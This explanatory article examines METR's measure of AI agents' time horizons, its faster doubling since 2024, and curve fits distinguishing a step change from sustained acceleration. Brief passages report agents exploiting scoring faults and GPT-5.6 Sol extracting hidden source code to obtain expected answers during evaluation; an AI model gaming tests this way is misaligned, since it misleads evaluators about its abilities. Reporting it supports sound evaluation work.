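# Has the growth of AI agents' time horizons stepped up once, or does it keep accelerating?

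## Time horizons and the faster doubling since 2024

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Its time horizon measures how hard a task it can manage, based on how long the task takes a person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons against release dates is now among the best known in the field.

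*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models released since 2024 have improved faster, and the latest figure, from November 2026, is one doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

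### How METR measures a horizon

The method starts with a set of tasks and the time each one takes a person. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from one minute to about 30 hours. The other seven, from RE-Bench, were machine learning research problems of about eight hours each. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading simulator thirty times faster. A program scores every attempt.

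METR measures human times by paying professionals in the relevant field to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average on a logarithmic scale, so that one very slow attempt does not dominate. The contractors have about five years' experience on average but don't know the particular project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an employee who already knows the project. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the times from its own quality checks.

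AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR puts each model in a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it, and does six independent runs per task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them. This gives each model a list of successes and failures, each paired with the human time for that task.

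METR fits a logistic curve to that list: an S-shaped curve for the probability of success, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of k. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, and it is always shorter.

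For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on METR's January 2026 suite. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a k of about 0.86. With those two numbers, the curve implies that the model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, from 80% for a task of about 12 minutes (its 80% horizon) to 50% for a one-hour task, 23% for a four-hour task and 14% for an eight-hour task.

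The time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limitations, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

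A model with a given 50% horizon may succeed consistently on some tasks of about that length and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are almost all software tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result. In other domains, METR has found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons.

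### From horizons to a doubling time

METR estimates the growth rate of horizons from the models that set a record when they came out. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by b doublings per day, the doubling time is 1/b days.

Even a crude comparison of two models at a time shows the faster pace. On the January 2026 suite, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 713 days later, has a horizon of 60 minutes, which is an increase by a factor of 17, or 4.1 doublings at 174 days each. Over the next 273 days, the record rose to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, or 2.4 doublings at 113 days each. METR's own fits use all the record-setting models in a period, so they depend less on the two end points.

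The table below gives ten measurements. METR has used three task suites: TH1 (March 2025), TH1.1 (January 2026) and TH2 (November 2026). The GPT-2 figure comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of the first study. METR published the figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 with TH1.1. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), whose author works at METR. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from a news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits it to The Information.

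| Model | Released | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | TH1 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | TH1.1 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | TH1.1 | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | TH1.1 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.1 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.1 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
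| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | TH2 | about a work week | – |

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples the tasks, the families of similar tasks and the individual runs, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that holds 95% of the results. The intervals have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction. They are wider for the strongest models because few tasks in the suite are hard enough for those models to fail, and METR marks estimates above 16 hours on TH1.1 as unreliable. Comparisons between models are slightly more certain than the intervals suggest, since the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. The January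 figures also predate METR's 3 March 2026 correction of an error in its curve fitting, so their last digits are not very reliable.

The table has a gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra because METR does not measure every model and had trouble measuring some that it did test. In June 2026, METR began a TH1.1 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated on the same standard scaffold.

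### The successive estimates

The original estimate of a seven-month doubling time covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to those of early 2025. Kwa and colleagues noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence was thin then. When they left out the very short tasks and looked only at 2023 to 2025, the growth rate was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

Later models and the change of task suite both strengthened the hint. For TH1.1, METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The next table gives the doubling times in days. The TH1 figures include models up to November 2025, and METR still rounds the 196-day doubling time (95% interval 162 to 223) to seven months.

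| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 (TH1 figures for the models before 2023) |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

In both columns of the table, the doubling time shrinks as the window starts later, which is the speed-up. The new suite also gives a faster rate than the old one for the same years. METR traces this second effect to the two ends of the trend line. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, so the line between them became steeper. METR attributes this to the added tasks coming from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new suite's doubling time of 131 days lies within the old suite's interval (129 to 211 days), but the suites share most of their tasks, so that interval overstates how much the two figures should differ by chance.

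The unchanged doubling time of 196 days in the top row is weak evidence that growth did not speed up. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and carried over their old values. Because those three early points stayed the same, a line fitted to all seven years of data changes little even if growth sped up in the last two. METR did find that the straight line fitted slightly less well than before.

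The TH1.1 doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days come from nested windows, not successive periods. Each later window leaves out more of the slow early years. The doubling times would shrink this way whether the growth rate jumped once around 2024 or had been rising gradually all along.

### METR's update of November 2026

By February 2026 TH1.1 was already nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), meaning that the best models passed most of it. METR needed longer tasks. It published results on a new suite on 20 November, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original one, along with more open-ended work, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*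 (2026) relates. (On a few tasks that call for judgement, the models still fell short of people.)

The main results, given in Faisal's report, are that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. This is a bigger limitation than it was in 2025, when the tasks that determined a model's horizon were short enough for METR to pay people to do them. But TH1.1 already relied mostly on estimates for its longest tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

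Faisal's report does not give a starting year for the models behind its doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Growth looks faster than it did in January if the models start in 2023, where the comparable TH1.1 figure is 131 days, but slower if they start in 2024, where it is 89 days. The change of suite makes either comparison less certain, since the previous change moved the 2023 figure by 34 days with hardly any new models involved. The safest reading is that the fast pace has lasted into late 2026, but the 3.6-month figure alone cannot show whether the pace has changed.

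Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and a set of diagnostics for the time horizon. An outside check, dated nine days after the update, examines how METR treats human times. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) lets those times vary, includes failed human attempts, and traces the effects on horizons and doubling times. The horizons were fairly sensitive to these changes. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doubling times shifted by less than 10% in every variation. This is roughly what one would expect, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows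 or shrinks with task length can distort the doubling time.

### What changed in the models

The speed-up came at about the same time as a change in how companies train their models. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using an enormous amount of human writing, and then applies reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes whatever led to high scores more likely. This suits programming and mathematics, because a computer can run a program's tests or check an answer millions of times without human supervision. It works much less well for choosing a promising research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to show.

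Developers had used RL for years, mostly to make chatbots helpful and polite. In late 2024 the first reasoning models appeared, trained largely by RL to write out their reasoning at length before answering or acting. They learned to try an approach, notice that it fails and go back, which is valuable on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues thought that horizons had grown mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools.

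Models that work longer also cost more to run because they use more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. A reasoning model that writes fifty pages before it acts uses far more than one that answers at once. A higher time horizon can therefore come from better training, more inference compute per attempt, or both. METR limits the text and time in each run, and checks afterwards whether the text limit was high enough.

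It was unclear beforehand how much RL would speed up progress. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen a reasonable case that a large scale-up of RL would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The same post put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and judged that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps. Unlike METR's figures, these three cover separate periods, and the doubling time gets shorter from each period to the next. But the 2024 and 2025 figures each rest on a year or less of data.

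### Why the shape of the speed-up matters

The evidence so far fits three accounts. The growth rate may have stepped up once, when companies learned to scale RL, and now be steady at the faster pace. The doubling time may instead be shrinking continually, in which case it will fall below 3.6 months. Or the faster growth may be temporary, and the doubling time will return to seven months.

The doubling time strongly affects forecasts of when AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 working hours. In March 2025 they projected that AI would reach that horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. A simple extrapolation starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour in February 2025, which must double 7.4 times to reach 167 hours. That would happen in the middle of 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or in May 2027 if each takes 3.6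 months. So far, measured horizons have stayed close to the faster trend, which reaches 40 hours, a working week, in September 2026. On the slower trend, the horizon would be between six and seven hours at that point.

Even people close to the data have found it hard to choose a growth rate. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra guessed higher because the recent pace might be faster. By early March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is about equal to Cotra's 80th percentile.

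From a 40-hour horizon in the autumn of 2026, a month-long task is two doublings away. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would get there in about seven months, in the spring of 2027. If the doubling time went back to seven months at once, they would take about fourteen months, until around the end of 2027. If it instead shrank by a tenth with each doubling, they would get there less than two weeks sooner than at the current pace. The dates are further apart for tasks that take a person a year, or some 2,000 hours. Agents would reach those in early 2028 if the doubling time keeps shrinking at that rate, in the middle of 2028 if it stays at 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if it goes back to seven.

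## Step change, temporary burst and sustained acceleration defined

The three accounts agree about the past and differ about the growth rate from here on, so the growth rate is the natural thing to define them by. Let H(t) be the longest 50% horizon among the models released by month t, and let y(t) be its base-2 logarithm:

y(t) = log₂ H(t)

The slope of y is then the number of doublings per month, which is about 0.14 for a doubling time of seven months and about 0.28 for one of 3.6 months.

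| Reading | Slope of y | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | Constant | Constant |
| Step change in growth rate | Switches once from one constant value to a higher one | Falls once, then stays there |
| Temporary burst | Rises for a time, then returns to its old value | Falls, then recovers |
| Sustained acceleration | Rises without end, past any fixed value | Keeps shrinking towards zero |

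In a level jump, the horizon rises suddenly, but its growth rate is the same before and after. Suppose horizons double every seven months and, halfway through a two-year period, a new technique quadruples them overnight. Over the two years the horizon doubles 5.4 times, 3.4 from the trend and 2 from the jump. Comparing only the first and last models would give a doubling time of 4.4 months, even though the underlying trend stayed at seven.

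A temporary burst eventually looks much like a level jump. Once the old slope returns, the horizon runs parallel to its old path but higher up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives the example of two years at a 3.5-month doubling time followed by a return to seven months. Horizons then stay about ten times longer than they would have been, or about two years ahead of the old schedule.

A level jump and a change of slope can also happen together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found both in three of the four measures of ability it examined in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). On those measures, reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay describes a similar pattern in AECI, Anthropic's internal index of model ability. METR had argued against a jump alone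 as the explanation for the index's recent rise. dprkay found that a jump at the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models fits the data quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep.

### Two forms of sustained acceleration

"Faster than exponential" does not pick out a particular curve. One simple choice is a quadratic:

y(t) = y(0) + bt + ct², with c above zero

The slope is b + 2ct, so it rises by the same amount every month. The doubling time keeps getting shorter, but the horizon is finite at every date.

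The other common choice makes each doubling take a fixed fraction r less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used this form, with r at 10%, for the accelerating case in the AI 2027 scenario. If the first doubling takes d months, the second takes d(1 − r), the third d(1 − r)², and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

T = d + d(1 − r) + d(1 − r)² + … + d(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹

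Multiplying both sides by (1 − r) gives nearly the same sum, shifted along by one term. Subtracting it from the original leaves rT = d − d(1 − r)ⁿ, so

T = d[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] / r

As n grows, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks to nothing and T approaches d/r. Infinitely many doublings fit into d/r months, and on that date the curve reaches infinity. Solving the same equation for the horizon gives

H(t) = H(0) × (1 − rt/d)^(−k), where k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r)

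With r at 10%, k is about 6.6. The bracket falls to zero at d/r, and a negative power of zero is infinite.

The wait until the horizon becomes infinite, d/r, depends only on the first doubling time d and the shrink fraction r, so halving r doubles the wait. The starting horizon has no effect. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal points out how odd this is, since with the same d and r, a model that starts with a horizon of a nanosecond reaches infinity on the same date as one that starts with 15 minutes.

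An accelerating curve reaches infinity in this way if and only if its doubling times add up to a finite total. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general condition for any growing quantity, as an integral of the time needed for each small gain. For horizons, this integral amounts to the sum of the doubling times. On the shrinking-doubling curve the sum is d/r, which is finite. On the quadratic curve, the nth doubling eventually takes a time roughly proportional to 1/√n, and the sum is infinite. Even doubling times that shrink faster, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, have no finite total. They produce a double exponential, which outgrows every ordinary exponential but has a finite value on every date.

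Few people take the infinity literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field does, and treats the infinite date as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* adds that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might have a horizon of thousands or billions of years but not an infinite one. The choice of curve still matters well before that point. titotal fitted both forms to METR's early data, and they matched it almost equally well. The shrinking-doubling curve, with r at 8.4%, reached infinity by 2030, when the quadratic was still at a few months.

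### A worked example

The next table follows four paths that start with a horizon of one hour and a doubling time of four months, shortly after the doubling time fell from seven months. The quadratic path starts with a slope of a quarter of a doubling per month and curves just enough to match the shrinking-doubling path after one year.

| Months from start | Back to 7-month doubling after a year | Steady 4-month doubling | Quadratic | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
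|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 h | 8 h | 10 h | 10 h |
| 18 | 14 h | 23 h | 41 h | 51 h |
| 24 | 26 h | 64 h | 186 h | 415 h |
| 36 | 86 h | 512 h | about 5,700 h | 3.8 million h |

The steady path represents a step change that has already happened. Its horizon doubles three times in the first 12 months, reaching 8 hours, and three more times in the next 12, reaching 64 hours. The temporary burst follows the same path for the first year, so even perfectly precise measurements of horizons in that year could not distinguish the two. In the second year, the burst path adds 12/7 (about 1.7) doublings and ends at 26 hours.

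On the shrinking-doubling path, d/r is 4/0.1, or 40 months. The bracket in the formula is 0.7 after 12 months, which gives a horizon of a little over 10 hours, and 0.4 after 24 months, which gives 415 hours. By the end of the third year, each doubling takes about two weeks. The quadratic continues past month 40, when its horizon is roughly 20,000 hours, or ten years of a person's working time, and its doubling time is just over two months.

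At one year the highest and lowest paths are about 30% apart, which is much less than the error in METR's measurement of a single model. At two years they differ by a factor of 16, although the steady path and the burst are still within a factor of 2.5 of each other. Acceleration with a smaller shrink fraction would take longer to detect. With r at 5%, the accelerating path reaches 9 hours after one year and about 124 hours after two.

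A level jump is easier to spot in this example. If the speed-up had been only a jump that ended by month zero, the horizon would be 3.3 hours after one year and 11 hours after two.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the growth rate steps up twice, with horizons doubling every 7 months for two years, every 3.5 months for the next two, and every 2.3 months for two more. The slope of log horizon then rises by the same amount at each step. Growth is exponential within each phase, but a quadratic in log horizon can pass through the start and end of every phase, and the horizons on the two curves never differ by more than about 35%. With errors as large as METR's, it would be very hard to tell a series of steps from a smooth acceleration over the six years.

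The two descriptions still lead to different forecasts. If acceleration is smooth, next year's doubling time should be shorter than this year's, but if progress comes in steps, the doubling time should stay the same until the next breakthrough, and forecasters have to predict when that will come. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models progress with S-shaped curves, on which gains speed up and later slow down, and concludes that forecasting depends mainly on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

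A series of level jumps can also look like steady exponential growth over a long period, if the jumps are proportionally equal and evenly spaced. In a sense every horizon trend is a series of jumps, because the record rises only when a company releases a better model. The definitions therefore need a time scale. Two or three years is reasonable for time horizons, since shorter periods contain only a handful of record-setting models.

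A step may also be gradual, since companies did not all adopt the new training methods at once. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models has no entry from another company until Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Suppose the slope climbs evenly from a 7-month doubling time to a 4-month one over 18 months. Measured in successive half-years, the doubling time would be 6.2 months, then 5.1, then 4.3. An observer at that point might well expect it to keep shortening, but it would then settle at four months. The successively shorter doubling times that ryan_greenblatt gave in August 2025 could be the middle of such a step or, equally, the start of a sustained acceleration.

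Attempts to date the change also suggest that it was not perfectly abrupt, or at least that the data are insufficient to date it precisely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, but in October 2024 on METR's time horizons. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fitted a line with one bend to METR's data and got February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model. Repeated fits for the date of the bend gave a median of late April 2024, with a 5th percentile at the start of 2023 and a 95th in May 2024. A gradual change in slope still counts as a step change if the slope settles at a new constant value, which only later models can show.

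The last awkward case is an acceleration that levels off. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how this could happen if AI systems increasingly did the work of building their successors. Progress would start as a steady exponential driven by human researchers. The growth rate would then rise as AI took over more of the work, until each round of improvement took as little time as physically possible. Growth would then be exponential again, but much faster, and would eventually reach a ceiling on ability. The growth rate's rise would slow before it stopped, so a clean superexponential curve would fit only part of the acceleration.

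A slope that rises for a while and then stops rising is not, strictly, sustained acceleration. In practice, a forecaster would care more about the time horizon at which it stops rising. If the slope rises until AI can do tasks that take a person a year, the accelerating curve is the right one for planning up to that point.

### Why "one-time" is also a claim about causes

An acceleration that levels off and a step that takes 18 months can produce exactly the same curve, with a slope that rises for a while and then stays constant. They differ in why the slope rose, so calling the speed-up "one-time" makes a claim about its cause that a chart of past horizons can't confirm.

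A single change in how companies train models could affect the growth of time horizons in any of three ways. If the new method gives only a fixed improvement, time horizons jump once. If the method speeds up progress only while companies scale it up from a small base, the result is a temporary burst. *METR Time Horizons* expects this for RL, with a slower pace returning in 2026 or 2027 as RL comes to use a sizeable share of all computing. If the method makes every later increase in computing or research effort more productive, the growth rate rises and stays higher. titotal also distinguishes between the last two possibilities, writing that training models to act as agents may have moved progress onto a faster exponential, or the recent gains may be a blip.

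We also can't safely infer the cause from the shape of the curve. A chart with one bend could reflect a cause that can never recur or the first in a series of similar discoveries. To argue that the step was one-time, one has to identify what changed and explain why nothing of comparable size is likely to follow. Identifying what changed is already difficult because, as Epoch AI notes, companies made several changes within a few months: they used more inference compute, relied more heavily on RL, and had models write out their reasoning. Gains from one of these could run out while gains from another continue.

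Sustained acceleration also needs a causal explanation. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* calls growth "inherently" superexponential if there is some reason for horizons to grow faster than exponentially even without substantial automation of AI research. One such reason would be that skill at week-long tasks carries over easily to year-long ones. A shrinking doubling time would not by itself show that growth was inherently superexponential, because AI systems that speed up research could also shorten the doubling time.

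## What curve fitting can and cannot show

Several people have tried to determine the shape of the speed-up by fitting different curves to past measurements and comparing how well each one fits. These comparisons show fairly well whether the growth rate changed, but they give much less evidence about what followed, because steady growth at a new, faster rate looks nearly the same as continuing acceleration over two years of noisy data.

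### Two ways to score a curve

A parameter is an adjustable number in a curve, and adding more of them can only improve the curve's fit to past data. A straight line has two parameters, its height and its slope. A line with one bend has four, because it also needs a date for the bend and a second slope. A line with enough bends could pass through every point on the chart and still be useless for prediction.

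The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) deals with this by charging for each parameter. For an ordinary least-squares fit it is, apart from a constant,

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. The curve with the lower score wins. With 12 AI models, a bent line beats a straight one only if it reduces the squared gaps by more than 34%. This is a lower bar than it sounds. If the true path were straight and the models scattered randomly around it, two ordinary extra parameters would clear the bar about one time in five (one time in nine with 17 models). A search for the best bend date probably has more freedom than one ordinary parameter, so false alarms may be more common still.

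In cross-validation, the analyst hides the later data, fits each curve to the time horizons of the early AI models, uses it to predict the hidden ones, and measures the errors. A curve that fits noise in the early data will usually predict badly. But the test only covers forecasts as long as the hidden period, and it can't correct for the fact that people normally choose which curves to try after seeing all the data.

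### A single break can pass for a curve

Suppose horizons double every 7 months for two years and every 3.5 months for the next two, and an analyst knows the horizon exactly on every date. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons accounts for 97% of their variation, even though the growth rate doubled halfway through.

A quadratic fits better, typically missing the true horizon by 9% and never by more than 25%. It curves clearly upward, although both halves of the data are perfectly straight. Its doubling time falls from 12.4 months at the start to 4.7 months at the break and 2.9 months at the end, where the true figure is 3.5. If growth then stays steady, the quadratic's forecast is too high by a factor of 1.6 after six months, 2.6 after a year and 10 after two years.

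Conversely, if the data come from that quadratic, the best-fitting line with one bend has doubling times of 6.8 and 3.6 months. Its typical miss is again 9%, so an analyst could easily report a single step where there was none.

So curvature across the whole period is weak evidence for sustained acceleration. Curvature among the models released after the break is more relevant, but there are few such models.

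### METR's first comparison and the search for a bend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared only three shapes in METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In the later version of the paper, they fitted the horizon with a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. The exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon, whichever version of the data they used. The other two fitted poorly.

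Kwa and colleagues chose not to try more flexible curves because they had only 12 frontier models. A double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can never fit the data worse. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and METR notes that small differences in the data can therefore produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-curve to METR's data in February 2026 and estimated that growth had already started to slow. The record time horizon has since reached about a working week, up from about five hours in November 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a curve that was already flattening.

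None of the three shapes METR compared had a bend, so the comparison couldn't detect a change in growth rate. The exponential's close fit doesn't rule one out either, as the 97% in the example shows. The one hint of a change was that OpenAI's o3 lay further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). But only seven frontier models dated from 2024 and 2025, and Kwa and colleagues couldn't tell whether the faster recent trend was noise. They recommended a change-point analysis, a formal test for a break, if the faster growth continued.

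The forum post that dated the bend to February or March 2024 compared a straight line with a bent one on METR's record-setting models, and the bent line had the better BIC. The author then repeated the comparison several thousand times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time, and the bent line still did clearly better. This makes it unlikely that one odd model produced the bend. It does less to rule out chance in general, because every reduced set keeps most of the same measurement errors.

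A commenter thought BIC was arbitrary and suggested starting from subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of the straight line, and updating them on the data. The two approaches are close in practice, because a BIC advantage of d multiplies the odds by roughly e^(d/2). An advantage of 6 for the bend would turn odds of 4 to 1 against it into 5 to 1 in its favour.

The early date of the bend puzzled the post's author, since the first reasoning model came out only in September 2024. A sudden jump in the horizon could explain some of the gap between the bend and that release. Suppose the first reasoning models immediately doubled the horizon and cut the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5. Extended backwards, the steeper line meets the old one seven months before the jump, in February 2024. A fitted line that can bend but not jump will therefore tend to bend too early. This can't be the whole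 explanation if, as the post's author argued, several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend.

That analysis compared the bent line only with a straight line. The bent line's better fit is decent evidence that the growth rate changed, but a smooth curve might also have fit better than the straight line.

### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

Epoch AI compared broken lines with smooth curves directly in its April 2026 study, on four measures of ability:

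- the Epoch Capabilities Index, with data back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons on TH1.1
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems.

For the mathematics and WeirdML indices, Epoch inferred each model's latent ability from its results on individual questions. It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the ability score and t is time. The last column shows what each curve means when y is the logarithm of a time horizon.

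| Curve | Formula | Meaning for time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Steady exponential |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A level jump, a change in growth rate, or both |
| Piecewise line | A line with one bend, or none if BIC prefers that | A step change in growth rate, or steady growth |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight, fading acceleration |
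| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Sustained acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Sustained acceleration |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Double-exponential growth |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite horizon at date t₀ |

Epoch scored the curves by cross-validation with an expanding window. It fitted every curve to an initial window of at least four or five data points and predicted the results of later models. Then it added the next model to the window and repeated this. For METR's horizons, the first window ended in January 2024. Epoch recorded the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as its main test beforehand.

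Uneven release dates complicate any such test. If companies release models more often, the record rises in more frequent steps, and busy months carry more weight in the fit. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways: record-setting models only; the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; a daily series that carried the current record forward; and a daily series that joined the records with straight lines. The main conclusions were the same each time.

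The reasoning split predicted best overall on the capabilities index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Epoch based its estimate of a jump followed by growth two to three times as fast on this result. All three measures gave strong evidence against a single line since 2023.

The margin over the other flexible curves was much smaller. Epoch checked its rankings by leaving out one model at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily series. If a curve overtook the winner in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch counted it among the best. Epoch describes this check as approximate, not a formal statistical test. Several other faster-than-linear curves also performed well on each measure, and Epoch concluded that it couldn't pin down a precise growth rate.

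We should expect a near-tie even if there was a single break followed by steady growth. In the worked example, the quadratic was too high by a factor of only 1.6 after six months, which is within METR's usual interval for one model of about a factor of two each way. Two-year forecasts would separate the curves far better, but reasoning models had existed for only about 19 months when Epoch published.

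The reasoning split also benefited somewhat from hindsight. A year before Epoch's study, METR had noted a possible speed-up in 2024, and by the time of the study it was clear which models counted as reasoning models. Cross-validation tests the lines Epoch fitted to the two groups, but it can't test the decision to divide the models that way. The split also had no second line to fit in windows that closed before September 2024, so its success depends on a fairly small number of later forecasts.

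The split also cannot identify a cause. Companies changed several things about their models within the same few months, so labeling the models by any one of these changes would divide them in nearly the same way. Determining whether RL was the cause requires evidence about training.

Finally, Epoch's list has no curve for a temporary burst, in which the growth rate rises and later falls back. The study therefore provides no evidence against a burst, except that the faster growth hadn't visibly ended by April 2026.

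### The measure with no speed-up

A single line predicted the WeirdML V2 index best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's rules may be the reason. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and RL training has not focused on working under those limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

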